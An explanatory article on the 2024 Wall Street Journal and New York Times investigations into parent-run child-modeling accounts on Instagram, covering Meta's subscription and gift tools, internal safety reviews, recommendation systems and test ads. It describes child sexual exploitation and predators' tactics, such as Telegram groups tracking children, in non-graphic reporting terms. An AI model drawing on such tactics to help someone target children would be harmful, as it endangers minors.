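# Jeff Horwitz and Katherine Blunt's 2024 investigation of parent-run child accounts on Instagram

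## The two reports, the accounts and the payment tools

On 22 February 2024 The Wall Street Journal published "Meta Staff Found Instagram Subscription Tool Enabled Child Exploitation. The Company Pressed Ahead Anyway", an investigation by Jeff Horwitz and Katherine Blunt that the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. It covered accounts that parents run in their children's names on Meta's platforms Instagram and Facebook. Horwitz and Blunt reported that hundreds of these accounts were selling monthly subscriptions to extra pictures, often of young girls in swimwear or dancewear, and that the buyers were overwhelmingly men. The pictures were legal and showed no nudity, but Meta's safety staff had warned in 2023 that adults were using the subscription tool to profit from exploiting their children. Meta kept expanding the tool after the warning.

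Horwitz had reported on Meta for the Journal since at least 2021, when he wrote The Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. Blunt co-wrote the Journal's 2023 investigations of child safety on Meta's platforms with him.

The New York Times published a separate investigation on the same day, Jennifer Valentino-DeVries and Michael H. Keller's *A Marketplace of Girl Influencers Managed by Moms and Stalked by Men*. The two reports are easy to confuse because they describe many of the same practices and officials soon cited them together. The Arkansas Attorney General (2024) cited both in a letter to Meta that March on behalf of 27 states. The letter omits the word "Subscription" from the Journal's headline.

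The Journal's distinctive evidence came from unnamed people familiar with Meta's internal reviews. They told Horwitz and Blunt what two safety teams had found and proposed, and what Meta did instead. The reporters also examined some of the most popular parent-run modeling accounts, and a child-safety advocate gave them screenshots from forums outside Meta's platforms.

In *How The New York Times Uncovered and Visualized Dangers*, an interview republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Valentino-DeVries traced the story to searches for preteen influencers shortly before the pandemic. The searches turned up young girls posing as adult influencers would, on accounts that described themselves as parent-run and had wish lists and payment links. Valentino-DeVries and Keller set the idea aside for a couple of years and returned to it in 2023. Working from outside Meta, they gathered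 data from more than 5,000 accounts, interviewed parents and spent months monitoring groups on the messaging app Telegram. Their material is much better than the Journal's on how families come to run such accounts and who follows them, but the Journal had better sources on what Meta's managers knew and decided.

### Accounts in a child's name

Instagram's minimum age is 13. Meta says in *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) that an adult, such as a parent or talent manager, may run an account that represents a younger child if the account's bio (the short description at the top of a profile) makes clear that the adult manages it. If Meta learns that the child is running the account, it removes the account. A proposed settlement that the California attorney general announced in August 2026 would require Meta to find and remove users under 13.

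The age limit applies to the person operating an account, so a six-year-old can appear in every picture without breaking the rule. Meta internally calls this kind of account a "parent-managed minor account", shortened here to "parent-run account". The Journal reported mostly on child-modeling accounts, which are parent-run accounts that mainly post posed pictures of a child, often in swimwear or dancewear.

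Parents often keep running these accounts after the child is old enough to have her own. One mother told Valentino-DeVries and Keller that she had started her daughter's account in 2020, when the girl was 11 and too young to have one. By early 2024 the girl was old enough, but her mother still ran the account. It had more than 100,000 followers, some of whom paid $9.99 a month for more photos.

Parents usually start with something more ordinary in mind, such as a modeling career or discounts from clothing brands. The most successful girls can ask sponsors for $3,000 for a single Instagram post, the Times found, while others get free or discounted clothes and their families pay for hairstyling and makeup. A larger following improves a girl's chances with brands, which makes an account hard to give up once it has grown. Another mother, in Australia, asked the reporters whether she was supposed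 to just stop and walk away from numbers that big.

### Why an adults-only rule did not keep children out of paid content

Meta did have an age rule for payments. Only accounts belonging to adults could sell content or ask for donations, as the Journal reported, and the Times likewise found that Instagram allowed no subscriptions for anyone under 18. For gifts, Meta's tipping feature, the company spelled out its conditions in Meta's *Giving Creators More Ways to Earn Money on Facebook and Instagram* (2023): a creator needed a professional account, had to be over 18, had to comply with Meta's monetization policies and needed at least 5,000 followers. (The Journal puts the follower threshold at 1,000. The two figures may describe different dates or different versions of the program.)

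A parent can meet all of these conditions. The parent opens an account in the child's name and states in the bio that an adult manages it. As an adult, the parent qualifies for the payment tools, and then turns on subscriptions and posts pictures of the child for subscribers only. The age check applies to the person who receives the money, not to the child in the pictures.

Meta said it had other safeguards. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that the tools launched with "multiple checks on both creators and their content". He told the Times that parents were responsible for these accounts and could delete them at any time. The second answer is true, but it relies on the judgment of the parent who is selling the subscription.

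Some competitors had instead written rules about the content itself. Patreon, where creators sell memberships to their fans, requires a guardian's permission before a minor can open an account and bans underage modeling accounts. TikTok told the Journal that it bans the sale of underage modeling content. OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult material, has the strictest rules. It bars minors entirely and removes even wholesome pictures of children, which also excludes a large amount of harmless family material. A cooking influencer, for example, could not show her own family in the kitchen. A YouTube spokeswoman said the company would not inherently ban subscriptions to child-modeling content but does not allow communication between accounts and their followers.

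### Subscriptions

Followers who subscribe to a creator, Meta's word for a person who publishes to an audience, pay a monthly fee for content that other followers cannot see. The creator sets the price. Facebook had offered subscriptions since 2020. Instagram began testing them on 19 January 2022 with a handful of creators in the United States, according to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Subscriptions* (2022). Subscribers got exclusive live broadcasts and stories, and a badge beside their comments and messages that identified them to the creator.

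The badge reflects how Meta sold the product. Meta's launch post promised creators "deeper connections" with their most engaged followers, and the Journal noted that the company promoted communication with followers as a core feature. This is unremarkable for a musician or a fitness coach, but a parent-run account often offers an adult stranger a connection to a child. At the highest price the Times found, parents offered "ask me anything" chat sessions and behind-the-scenes photos. Child-safety experts told the Times that such features could make men believe they had a special bond with a girl, and make the girl believe she had to meet their needs.

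Meta widened access to subscriptions in stages, opening them to all eligible creators in the United States in November 2022 (Meta, *Introducing New Tools for Creators to Build Businesses on Facebook and Instagram*, 2022). Social Media Today reported that creators then needed more than 10,000 followers and could charge from $0.99 to $99.99 a month. The Times found dozens of parent-run subscriptions, priced from $0.99 to $19.99, in the bottom fifth of that range.

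By 6 November 2023, Meta counted more than a million active subscriptions on Instagram and had recently launched the feature in 35 more countries. It had also begun to show followers a "subscribe" button on creators' posts in their main feed. This expansion explains why the Times dates Instagram subscriptions to 2022, when they launched, while the Journal dates the broad rollout of subscriptions and tipping to 2023. Meta did not break the million down by type of creator, so it is unclear how many subscriptions were to pictures of children.

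### Gifts

To send a themed virtual gift for a particular Reel (a short video), a viewer spends Stars, a virtual currency bought in the Instagram app. The creator receives one US cent per Star, according to Neowin's *Meta brings Instagram Gifts for more users in the US*, and Meta pays out the total monthly. The sender gets no extra content in return.

Meta started testing gifts with a small group of American creators in November 2022. It extended them to more creators across the country on 8 February 2023, the date of Instagram's *Bringing More Gifts to Creators* (2023). By November, it had added 33 markets, two-thirds of them in Europe.

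The Journal found misuse of both subscriptions and gifts. Parents who sell subscriptions earn money by reserving some pictures for paying subscribers, which also hides those pictures from anyone who might object to them. Videos that receive gifts stay public, and creators earn more when more people watch.

### Why Meta wanted creators to earn money

Meta makes its money mainly from advertising, which needs a steady supply of content. The Journal described tips and subscriptions as part of an effort to give influencers a financial reason to produce it. These tools departed significantly from the advertising business and put Meta in competition with Patreon and OnlyFans. Social Media Today said Instagram's creator tools were meant to keep top talent aligned with the app.

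Meta gave up its share of subscription income to attract creators. In January 2022 it promised to take no fees until 2023 at the earliest. That June it moved the date to 1 January 2024 in *Expanding ways creators earn money on Facebook and Instagram* (2022), and by the time of the Journal's report it had extended the promise through at least the end of 2024. The promise never covered gifts, on which Meta collected a commission.

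Meta used the waiver in its defense, telling the Journal that because it took no cut of subscriptions, it had no financial incentive to encourage people to subscribe. This is a fair answer to the charge that Meta was taking a cut of each sale, but it is weaker as a general claim about motive. In its January 2022 launch post, Meta described a bonus program, part of a $1 billion investment in creators, that rewarded selected Facebook creators for each new subscriber they brought in. Meta evidently saw some value in new subscribers even without a fee, most likely because creators with a regular income stay on the platform and keep posting, and their audiences stay with them and see the ads.

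### The reporting that led to the 2024 investigation

The February 2024 report followed a series of stories by the same two reporters. On 7 June 2023 Horwitz and Blunt, in *Instagram Connects Vast Pedophile Network*, reported on accounts that openly traded sexual material involving children. Working with researchers at Stanford University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, they found that Instagram's recommendation system, which suggests accounts and posts to users based largely on their past behavior, was helping buyers and sellers find one another. Test accounts that viewed a single account in the network immediately received suggestions for more. Meta acknowledged problems in its enforcement and set up a child-safety task force that month. In *Our Work To Fight Online Predators* (2023), published on 1 December, Meta said that the task force had expanded its measures against "potentially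 suspicious adults", its term for adult users whose contact with young people it limits because of behavior such as repeatedly searching for suspect terms or drawing blocks and reports from teenagers. Meta would now also stop these adults from following one another on Instagram and would no longer recommend them to each other. A letter to Meta from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2023) and eight other members of Congress summarizes two of the Journal's follow-up reports. On 27 November, Horwitz and Blunt reported that Instagram had served sexualized videos to test accounts that followed young gymnasts, cheerleaders and influencers. On 1 December, they reported that Meta's action against offending groups and accounts was often ineffective. By February 2024 the Journal judged that the task force's work had been of limited effectiveness.

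The parent-run accounts were in some ways a harder case than the networks of June 2023. The earlier sellers were advertising illegal material, which Meta's rules already banned, and the company failed to find and remove them. The pictures on the parent-run accounts were legal, Meta's rules allowed the adults to run the accounts, and the payments went through a tool that Meta had built and was promoting. A reviewer who looked only at the pictures might see nothing to remove. The signs of trouble were mostly in who subscribed, what else those subscribers did on the platform, and what they and the parents wrote to each other, and Meta could see far more of this than any reporter could.

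## What Meta's safety staff found and what the company did

In spring 2023 Sarah Adams, a Canadian mother and social-media activist, drew attention to a group of Instagram accounts selling bikini photos of teen and tween girls. Meta's reviews then confirmed that parent-run modeling accounts were catering to users who had shown a sexual interest in children elsewhere on the platform. Two teams raised alarms about the subscription tool in internal reports, according to the Journal investigation carried by To Vima.

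The staff may have started before Adams did. The Wall Street Journal's June 2024 follow-up, *The Influencer Is a Young Teenage Girl*, cites internal documents and dates the staff's work on parent-run subscription accounts to early 2023. The two articles may describe separate, overlapping reviews. Both place the findings in 2023, while Meta was still extending subscriptions to new countries.

### What the reviews found

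The staff found hundreds of parent-run accounts selling subscriptions, and the accounts' audience was overwhelmingly male. The buyers were often open about their sexual interest in the children, in comments on posts or in messages to the parents. The staff also concluded that Meta had launched the payments feature without basic child-safety protections.

The Journal's June article drew on documents about what subscribers did elsewhere on Instagram. Meta staff had reviewed a sample of subscribers and determined that nearly all showed malicious behavior toward children. Most of what these users liked or saved was photos of children, material that sexualized children and, in some cases, illegal material. This activity is better evidence than the comments alone, because a comment such as a heart emoji under a dance photo is ambiguous.

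"Nearly all" should be read with caution because the Journal does not give the size of the sample or explain how the staff chose it, and another figure from the same internal work is much lower. One mother's account had 428 subscribers paying for extra pictures of her daughter, and the staff found problematic behavior by about 42% of them, or roughly 180 people. The staff may have used different tests for "malicious" and "problematic", or this account may have attracted fewer such subscribers than most.

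The reviews found that some parents understood they were producing content for other adults' sexual gratification. Some made sexual jokes about their children or drew their daughters into sexual exchanges with subscribers, and some discussed offering additional content on other platforms. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that staff thought the parents knew their subscribers' motives "in every case", but this seems to cover only the accounts that sold extras or took part in sexual discussions. The reviews did not find that all parent-run accounts were courting such buyers. Some parents of well-known young models have said they saw subscriptions as part of a valuable online profile, even if some of the interest was inappropriate. A rule requiring Meta to prove bad intent would miss these parents, although their subscribers might be largely the same people.

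The reporting establishes that the problem was real and that Meta's staff thought it serious, but not how common it was. For the February report, Horwitz and Blunt depended on unnamed people describing unpublished reports. The documents cited in June make the findings about subscribers firmer, but readers still have only the Journal's account of them. The bigger gap is that the reporting counts "hundreds" of bad accounts without giving the total number of parent-run accounts selling subscriptions. Hundreds would be a large share of a thousand accounts but a small share of tens of thousands.

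### How software can match these buyers with children

The staff also found that Meta's recommendation systems were promoting child-modeling accounts to likely pedophiles, which could have happened without anyone at Meta intending it.

Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, testified at trial that, in general, developers set the goals and Meta's software uses its record of past behavior to predict what each user is most likely to engage with next. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (August 2026) adopts much of this testimony.

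Suppose a man follows three young dancers, likes their photos and lingers on their videos. Instagram records this, and its software predicts that he will engage with similar accounts, so it suggests more young dancers. When he follows some of them, the software gets more evidence for the same prediction, and its next suggestions are even closer to what he wants. The software needs no information about why he is looking. A 14-year-old dancer who follows the same accounts may leave a similar record and get similar suggestions.

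The man's activity also helps the accounts he visits reach more people, including more men like him. Instagram promotes posts that draw engagement, and the Journal found that these men tend to engage heavily, with likes, comments and long viewing times. The mother of the girl with 428 subscribers at first spent hours a day blocking users. She later blocked fewer of the men because driving them away would probably have ended her daughter's chances as an influencer.

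*On Instagram, a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old* (Keller and Valentino-DeVries, 2024) described a similar problem with advertising. A children's jewelry maker promoted photos of a young girl to users interested in parenting, ballet and other topics that Meta identified as appealing mostly to women. The reporters found that such ads can unintentionally reach adult men, and convicted sex offenders responded to a test ad by asking about the child.

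Meta may have been able to prevent a match even if nobody intended it. Narayanan testified that the company could give safety and well-being more weight in what its software optimizes for. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director who later advised Instagram on well-being, testified in the same trial that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, and that it works just as well for a user whose interest is "little girls".

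### What Meta knew from earlier documents

The New Mexico judgment also cites internal documents that predate Instagram subscriptions. In June 2019 Meta found in tests that Instagram recommended similar accounts to users who followed minors' accounts, and showed them photos of teenagers in Explore, its page for discovering posts. An internal document from that month reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote in a chat that the feature People You May Know was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that violated Meta's rules.

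The 26% is hard to interpret without a comparison, and a separate federal case provides one. According to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025), a June 2019 report found that minors made up 27% of the follow recommendations shown to "groomers", Meta's term for accounts it had already identified as behaving in a predatory way toward children, compared with 7% of those shown to all adults. That ratio, 3.9, is presumably the source of the "nearly four times" that a witness cited to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026).

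Bloomberg Law also reported that Instagram had recommended 2 million minors' accounts to groomers over three months. After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, drawing on a court filing, gives nearly the same number but dates it to 2023. Bloomberg's 2019 date looks more likely, because Bloomberg was describing the report as the Federal Trade Commission presented it in court. The filing After Babel drew on also describes a 2022 audit, which found that Instagram recommended 1.4 million potentially dangerous adults to teenagers in a single day.

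Meta said the documents in the federal case were years old and taken out of context. It said it began restricting recommendations for potentially suspicious adults in 2018, and that technology introduced in 2021 stops these adults from finding, following or interacting with teenagers' accounts. The age of the documents is a fair objection to using them as proof of how Instagram worked in 2023. They also concern minors' own accounts, where the danger is that an adult will contact the child directly, and they don't mention subscriptions. But they show that Meta had measured this kind of match four years before its staff found it again on child-modeling accounts. Fortune (2024) reported on more internal messages, from 2020 and 2021, which became public a month before the Journal's investigation and showed that employees knew of the dangers of People You May Know.

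The 2021 protections may also help explain why parent-run accounts were exposed. Meta described them as protections for teenagers' accounts, but a parent-run account belongs to an adult. If the software went by the account holder's age, it would have treated a seven-year-old's modeling page as an adult's account.

### Ban, register or screen

Meta's safety staff formally recommended requiring accounts that sold subscriptions to child-focused content to register so that the company could monitor them. People familiar with the reviews told Horwitz and Blunt that Meta could also have banned subscriptions to accounts that feature child models. Meta chose to build an automated system that would stop suspected pedophiles from being offered subscriptions to parent-run accounts, rather than restrict the sellers.

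The great advantage of a ban is that Meta would not have to work out what any particular buyer or parent is thinking, but it would still have to recognize child-modeling accounts, which are hard to define. A girl in a leotard may be advertising dancewear or posting her competition results. Too broad a definition would take income from harmless family accounts, but sellers could evade a narrow one by changing how they describe themselves. Parents could also move their paid content to another platform, as some had already discussed. The free pictures would then stay on Instagram, and its recommendation system could keep promoting them.

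Registration would have kept honest sellers in business and given Meta both a list of accounts to watch and the missing count of such accounts. To make this work, Meta would need enough reviewers to check subscriber-only posts and the messages around them, and a clear rule for pictures that are legal but plainly aimed at the wrong audience. The parents with most to hide would be the least likely to register, so Meta would still have to search for unregistered sellers, but it could at least cut off their payments for failing to register.

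Screening buyers appeals to a company trying to expand a product because it does not disturb ordinary subscribers and families. But it works only if a buyer has left a record on Meta's platforms that its software can recognize. Horwitz and Blunt reported that the technology did not always work and that a buyer could evade the subscription ban by opening a new account. Screening also does not stop a parent who knowingly caters to the buyers it is meant to block, because the parent can keep selling to whoever gets through.

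The choice looks odder given the staff's figures. If their sample was typical, a perfect screen would have turned away nearly every subscriber to these accounts. This would have affected sellers almost as much as a ban, but Meta would have had to judge each buyer correctly. The account with 428 subscribers would have kept about 250, including other young influencers and men Meta had no bad record of. Of the three options, the staff's recommendation seems the most useful first step, since Meta could have put it in place while working on either of the others. By June 2024 the company had announced its own ban.

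### The rules at other platforms

Several competitors had already restricted the sale of this content. TikTok bans the sale of underage modeling content in both its marketplace and its payment tools for creators. Creators must also be at least 18 to offer subscriptions, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Allows More Users to Earn Money on the App with Update*, and TikTok sets the same minimum for broadcasting live and sending gifts during a broadcast. As on Instagram, an adult selling pictures of a child could satisfy those age rules, so the content ban is the relevant rule here.

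According to Patreon's *Are there any age restrictions?*, users aged 13 to 17 need a guardian's permission to sell or buy a membership. This requirement offers little protection when the guardian is selling the pictures, but Patreon's separate ban on underage modeling accounts, which the Journal reported, covers that case. Patreon has since tightened its rules further with *Q4 2025 policy updates, now finalized with your input* (2026), which bars pages that feature sexualized imagery of real adults from including any images of real minors.

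OnlyFans has the easiest rule to apply. It bars content that shows or even refers to anyone under 18, according to The Week's *What you can and can’t share on OnlyFans*, so reviewers never have to decide whether a picture counts as modeling. OnlyFans told the British regulator Ofcom that it used both human and AI monitoring and evaluated more than 300,000 media files a day. Meta could hardly remove every child from Instagram, but it could have applied a similar rule only to paid content.

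YouTube, which had not ruled out subscriptions to child-modeling content, had the policy closest to Meta's. It tells people who post videos of minors to get a parent's or guardian's consent and to moderate the comments. The important difference is that YouTube bars communication between accounts and followers, while Meta was promoting it. Horwitz and Blunt reported these companies' rules but did not test how well the companies enforced them, so the comparison shows which policies were available but is weak evidence of which platform was safer in practice.

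### Expanding before the screening was ready

Meta expanded both subscriptions and gifts to new markets while it was still building its chosen safeguard, a system to screen buyers.

By February 2024, Meta had recently begun using a tool called Macsa, short for "Malicious Child Safety Actor", to check accounts that sold subscriptions for signs of suspicious activity involving children. The company said it would also screen buyers for pedophilic behavior but had not finished that work. Meta spokesman Andy Stone likewise told Valentino-DeVries and Keller that the company prevented accounts showing potentially suspicious behavior from using its payment tools and planned to limit their access to subscription content. The Journal also reported that blocked buyers could get around the system, so some buyer screening was probably already running.

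Meta had started with the sellers, although the buyers' behavior caused much of its staff's concern. A check on sellers could catch someone with a record of seeking out other people's children, but it might find nothing about a mother who had only posted legal pictures of her own daughter.

A lack of data does not easily explain the delay. Describing its child-safety work in December 2023, Meta said that it reviewed more than 60 signals to find potentially suspicious adults and had removed more than 90,000 accounts between August and December for showing enough of them. It also said it had improved its ability to stop people behind banned accounts from returning on the same device. Connecting such a system to a payment tool may have been difficult, but until Meta did so, a man it considered too risky to interact with teenagers might still have been able to pay for pictures of a younger child.

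### Meta's defense

Stone told the Journal that Meta had launched its payment tools with "a robust set of safety measures" and checks on creators and their content. He called the plan to keep likely pedophiles from subscribing to children's accounts "part of our ongoing safety work". Meta also said the programs were well monitored and defended its decision to expand subscriptions before the planned safety features were ready. The company gave the same statement to ABC7 News, a television station in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the quoted statements, Meta did not dispute that the two reviews took place or that they reached the conclusions the Journal described.

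Stone's claim about safety measures conflicts with the staff's view that the feature launched without basic child-safety protections. The two could both be narrowly accurate, because Meta checked sellers' ages and compliance with its payment policies, but those checks did not cover buyers. "Ongoing safety work" is a weak defense of Meta's choice to expand after its staff had identified the danger, even if the phrase reasonably describes protections that a company improves over time.

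Meta also argued that it took no commission on subscriptions, but this means it would have lost no commission income by suspending them for child-modeling accounts. Meta did take a commission on gifts, which the Journal found were also misused. Stone replied that a "send gift" button did not prove that Meta had paid the account, and that videos that draw money get an additional review. The button alone does not prove payment, but Meta handles the payouts and could have said whether it had paid those accounts.

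## What reporters found by examining accounts and audiences

The reporters relied on public profiles, estimates of who followed those profiles, interviews with parents, and conversations on other services in which men discussed the girls. They could not see Meta's records of what subscribers liked, saved or wrote in private.

### Accounts that Meta had already banned

Horwitz and Blunt reviewed some of the most popular parent-run modeling accounts on Instagram and Facebook and found that Meta had previously taken action against several of them. According to the text published by To Vima, Meta had banned one account in 2023 for child exploitation, but it had since returned, been verified by Meta and gained hundreds of thousands of followers. Other accounts that Meta had banned from Instagram were still selling child-modeling content on Facebook. In two cases, parent-run accounts were promoting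 posed photos of children to the 200,000 followers of a Facebook page for adult-content creators.

When Meta removed a main account, it often left its backup profiles up, and these continued to promote or sell the material Meta had tried to ban. The main accounts had advertised the backups in their bios, where a reviewer could have found them. Meta took down the accounts and acknowledged enforcement errors only after the reporters told its communications staff about the accounts and the company's past removals.

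These cases don't show how often Meta failed to enforce its bans, because the reporters chose popular accounts and did not publish how many they examined. Meta may also have kept many other banned sellers off its platforms. Still, these should have been easy cases, because Meta had already decided that the accounts broke its rules and nobody had to judge a borderline picture again. An account with hundreds of thousands of followers is also hard to overlook.

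Horwitz and Blunt also looked at the accounts that subscribed to child-modeling content. Many had explicitly sexual usernames. Those with public profiles appeared to follow mostly sexual cartoons and other adult content, along with children. The combination matters more than either part, because many adults follow pornography without any interest in children. The reporters could not check subscribers with private profiles.

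The misuse of gifts often involved people collecting other people's videos. Some popular accounts gathered suggestive clips of young girls from elsewhere and asked viewers for gifts, and the clips drew sexual comments from a mass audience. A girl's parents might never learn that a stranger was raising money with a video of her. Some posts with a "send gift" button promoted links to what the posts indicated were videos of child sexual abuse.

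The Journal found payment tools on other content that broke Meta's rules, including exploitative videos of vehicles hitting pedestrians and an account that claimed to livestream adult videos. This suggests that Meta's screening of accounts for payments was weak in general, not just for child modeling. A gift button may not prove that an account received money, as Stone said, but it shows that Meta had let the account ask for it.

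### Who follows 5,000 parent-run accounts

The New York Times reporters built a much larger sample. Keller described the method to Brené Brown in the podcast episode *A Marketplace of Girl Influencers Managed by Moms and Stalked by Men* (2024). An automated crawler collected accounts labeled as parent-managed, and the reporters and a few colleagues then spent weeks checking them by hand. To qualify, an account had to feature only children and include several pictures of a child in form-fitting or revealing clothing, from a bikini to yoga leggings and a cropped top. Valentino-DeVries said these were the accounts most likely to attract men. The results therefore do not represent all parent-run accounts on Instagram.

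Meta does not publish figures on who uses Instagram, so Valentino-DeVries and Keller used estimates from two audience-research firms, Modash and HypeAuditor. Men made up about 35% of the audience overall. Many accounts had a few thousand followers, most of them female, but many accounts with more than 100,000 followers had audiences that were over 75% male, and a few had audiences that were over 90% male.

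Both firms estimate these shares with their own algorithms. Komok's *How do you detect the age of Instagram users?*, a HypeAuditor help page, describes software that estimates age from facial features. Iren's *How do you detect Audience Age and Gender?*, another of the firm's help pages, describes inferring gender on TikTok from the profile pictures of followers and commenters. If HypeAuditor uses a similar method on Instagram, it would have trouble identifying the gender of a man whose profile picture is a cartoon or someone else's photo. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but such errors would have to be large, and concentrated in the biggest accounts, to produce the whole difference between small and large ones.

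One of the firms also calculated that the 5,000 accounts had 32 million connections to male followers. A connection is one man following one account, so a man who follows ten of the accounts counts ten times. The Times later found a man who followed 140 of them. If the men followed, for example, an average of ten accounts each, the 32 million connections would represent 3.2 million men.

An audience that is 75% male is odd for children's dancewear, whose buyers are mostly women, but the figure doesn't show how many of the men have a sexual interest in the child. Fathers, grandfathers, coaches, photographers and owners of dancewear shops all have ordinary reasons to follow a young dancer.

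The reporters' interviews help explain why the larger accounts have more men. Valentino-DeVries told Brown that parents who spent a lot of time each day blocking men generally had accounts with limited reach. Then a video might go viral and bring in more followers than they could check, or the parents might decide they wanted more followers. The owner of a small clothing company in Florida also kept "creepy" followers, as long as they stayed polite, because the business needed a large following. This explanation is plausible, but Instagram's recommendations could produce the same pattern by sending men to accounts that are already popular, and the audience estimates cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

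The Times also tested whether more revealing pictures drew more attention. In an interview republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Keller said the reporters had downloaded about 3 million images from 2.1 million posts and run them through image classifiers from Google and Microsoft that flag "racy" pictures. They counted only the pictures on which both classifiers agreed. Accounts that posted a larger share of such pictures got more likes and comments. The interview's introduction says the extra likes and comments came from male followers, but Keller describes a correlation only with the total number of likes and comments. That correlation doesn't show that revealing pictures drew the extra attention, since parents may have posted more of them because their accounts were popular.

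### What the parents and the men said

Valentino-DeVries and Keller interviewed more than 100 people, including parents and children. They first asked parents how they had got started, without mentioning safety, and every parent brought up the problem of men. Keller told Sy and Hastings, in *The dangers of parents sharing their children's lives on social media* (2024), that some parents spent the first and last minutes of their day blocking followers. The parents who agreed to talk may have been unusually worried, but the interviews correct the impression that most parents were courting these men. Valentino-DeVries told Brown that most were trying to keep the men away, and that the vast majority were not selling private images or used clothing.

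The parents disagreed about whether to keep their daughters off social media. A mother in Australia said she had been "feeding a pack of monsters" and warned others to keep their daughters away, while one in Alabama thought children who weren't on social media would be left behind, according to *Girl Influencers*, the Times's finalist entry in the Online Journalism Awards. Almost all of the parents believed they had found a safe way to run an account, usually because the mother managed it and the daughter never used it. This protects a girl from reading the messages, but men still accused families of producing explicit images, threatened to contact a daughter's school, and left packages at the family's home.

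Some parents asked Meta for help. One reported an explicit photo a man had sent in a private message, another reported an account that reposted children's photos with explicit captions, and a third reported a user who had offered $65,000 for sex with her child. Valentino-DeVries and Keller found that in these three cases Meta replied either that the messages did not violate its guidelines or that its staff had no time to review them. Parents who blocked too many accounts in a day said Meta then limited their ability to block or follow anyone. A former Meta investigator told the reporters that the company did not have enough people, resources or systems to deal with the problem.

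Stone replied that account holders can control who tags, mentions or messages them and who comments, and that parents can ban comments containing certain words. On the blocking limits, he said that accounts face restrictions for many reasons and that it was hard to know what had happened in these cases. The limits may well exist to stop automated abuse, which would make them sensible despite their bad side effect. But the controls Stone listed mostly deal with contact and do not stop a man from following a public account and looking at the pictures. A parent who wants to remove thousands of such men has to block them.

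In Telegram chat rooms that the Times monitored, men fantasized about abusing girls they followed on Instagram and traded information about which parents might sell private sets of pictures. One group had more than 4,000 members and kept a spreadsheet on nearly 700 children. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which monitors online exploitation, reviewed material from these groups and elsewhere at the reporters' request and identified child sexual abuse imagery of multiple underage Instagram models.

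The Journal had similar evidence from a child-safety advocate, whose screenshots showed forums where men reposted the girls' pictures, discussed whether particular parents would sell more in private and swapped tips on finding out where girls lived. Both sets of conversations leave little doubt about the men's intentions, and they show that legal pictures can help such men choose a child to pursue. They can't show what share of followers are men like this, because people join these groups to discuss the girls.

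A few men also built relationships with the families. One posted videos of girls thanking him for shopping trips and phones. The Times returned to these men in a report that Schonauer listed in *The Men Who Use Instagram to Groom Child Influencers* (January 2025). According to Ynetnews' summary of the report, *Shocking investigation shows parents trafficking daughters on Instagram*, some presented themselves to mothers as social-media professionals, and one ran his business from prison while serving 20 years for sexually exploiting children. Meta said it used technology to keep potentially suspicious accounts away from accounts that belong to teenagers or mainly feature minors.

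### The test advertisements

In May 2024 Keller and Valentino-DeVries published an experiment on how Instagram chooses an audience for a picture of a child. The children's jewelry maker had contacted the Times because her ads had gone almost entirely to men. The reporters opened two Instagram accounts and paid to promote her photos without text. Some ads showed a five-year-old girl with her face turned away. Others showed only the clothing and jewelry, or covered the girl with a black box. The reporters aimed all of them at people interested in topics such as childhood, dance and cheerleading.

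| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential audience, as Meta estimated it | 32% | 68% |
| Actual audience, clothing and jewelry only | 64% | 33% |
| Actual audience, with the child | 95% | 4% |

The table shows averages for one group of tests. Across all the ads, men made up about 80% of the audience. About half of the shift toward men happened without any child in the picture, so the most informative comparison is between ads with a child and ads without one. Adding the child raised the male share by 31 percentage points.

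Dozens of users responded directly, some offering to pay for sexual acts. The reporters matched names and pictures to public records and identified four convicted sex offenders who had messaged the accounts or liked or commented on the photos, and five other men with arrest records for crimes against children. There may have been more, since this method works only for people whose accounts reveal who they are. Some of the men said they had responded out of concern for the child. About three dozen of those who interacted with the ads also followed parent-run accounts from the February investigation. The reporters' count of nine men can't be converted to a rate without the total number of people who saw the ads.

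Instagram bans convicted sex offenders. The reporters used Meta's reporting tool to flag accounts belonging to such men, but the accounts stayed up for about a week. Meta removed them after the reporters contacted a company spokesman about them.

Dani Lever, a Meta spokeswoman, called the tests a "manufactured experience" that ignored the many factors that determine who sees an ad. Meta added that advertisers compete heavily for women's attention, that its estimate of the potential audience was never a guarantee, and that ads without text from new accounts were of low quality and so went to more men. These factors could reasonably explain why even the jewelry alone reached mostly men, but as Piotr Sapiezynski, a Northeastern University researcher who tests online algorithms, pointed out, they do not explain the effect of adding the child. Established businesses had also seen similar results.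 A dancewear shop in Pennsylvania said that men made up as much as 75% of its audience when it did not exclude them, and that few of them bought anything.

An earlier paper that Sapiezynski co-wrote suggests more caution in generalizing to all pictures of children. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) ran 200 Facebook ads for a career guide, varying only the stock photo of a face and the target audience. Ads with children's faces went 59% to women, a larger share than for faces of any other age group, while ads with teenage girls' faces went 57% to men. The Times ran its ads on a different platform, without text and with a picture of a child modeling clothes, and any of these differences might matter. Its result is good evidence about pictures like those on child-modeling accounts, but Meta's software evidently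 does not show every picture of a child mainly to men.

How much the test reveals about ordinary recommendations depends on why the ads went to men. Kaplan and colleagues explain that Facebook auctions each ad space on a user's screen. It multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, then adds a score for the ad's quality. An ad can therefore go to men because other advertisers bid more to reach women, or because the software predicts that men will respond. Nobody bids for ordinary recommendations, so only the prediction applies to them. Competition for women should affect ads with and without the child about equally, so prediction is the likelier reason for the gap between them. Dean Eckles, a former Facebook data scientist now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Times that there were "huge similarities" between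 the two systems.

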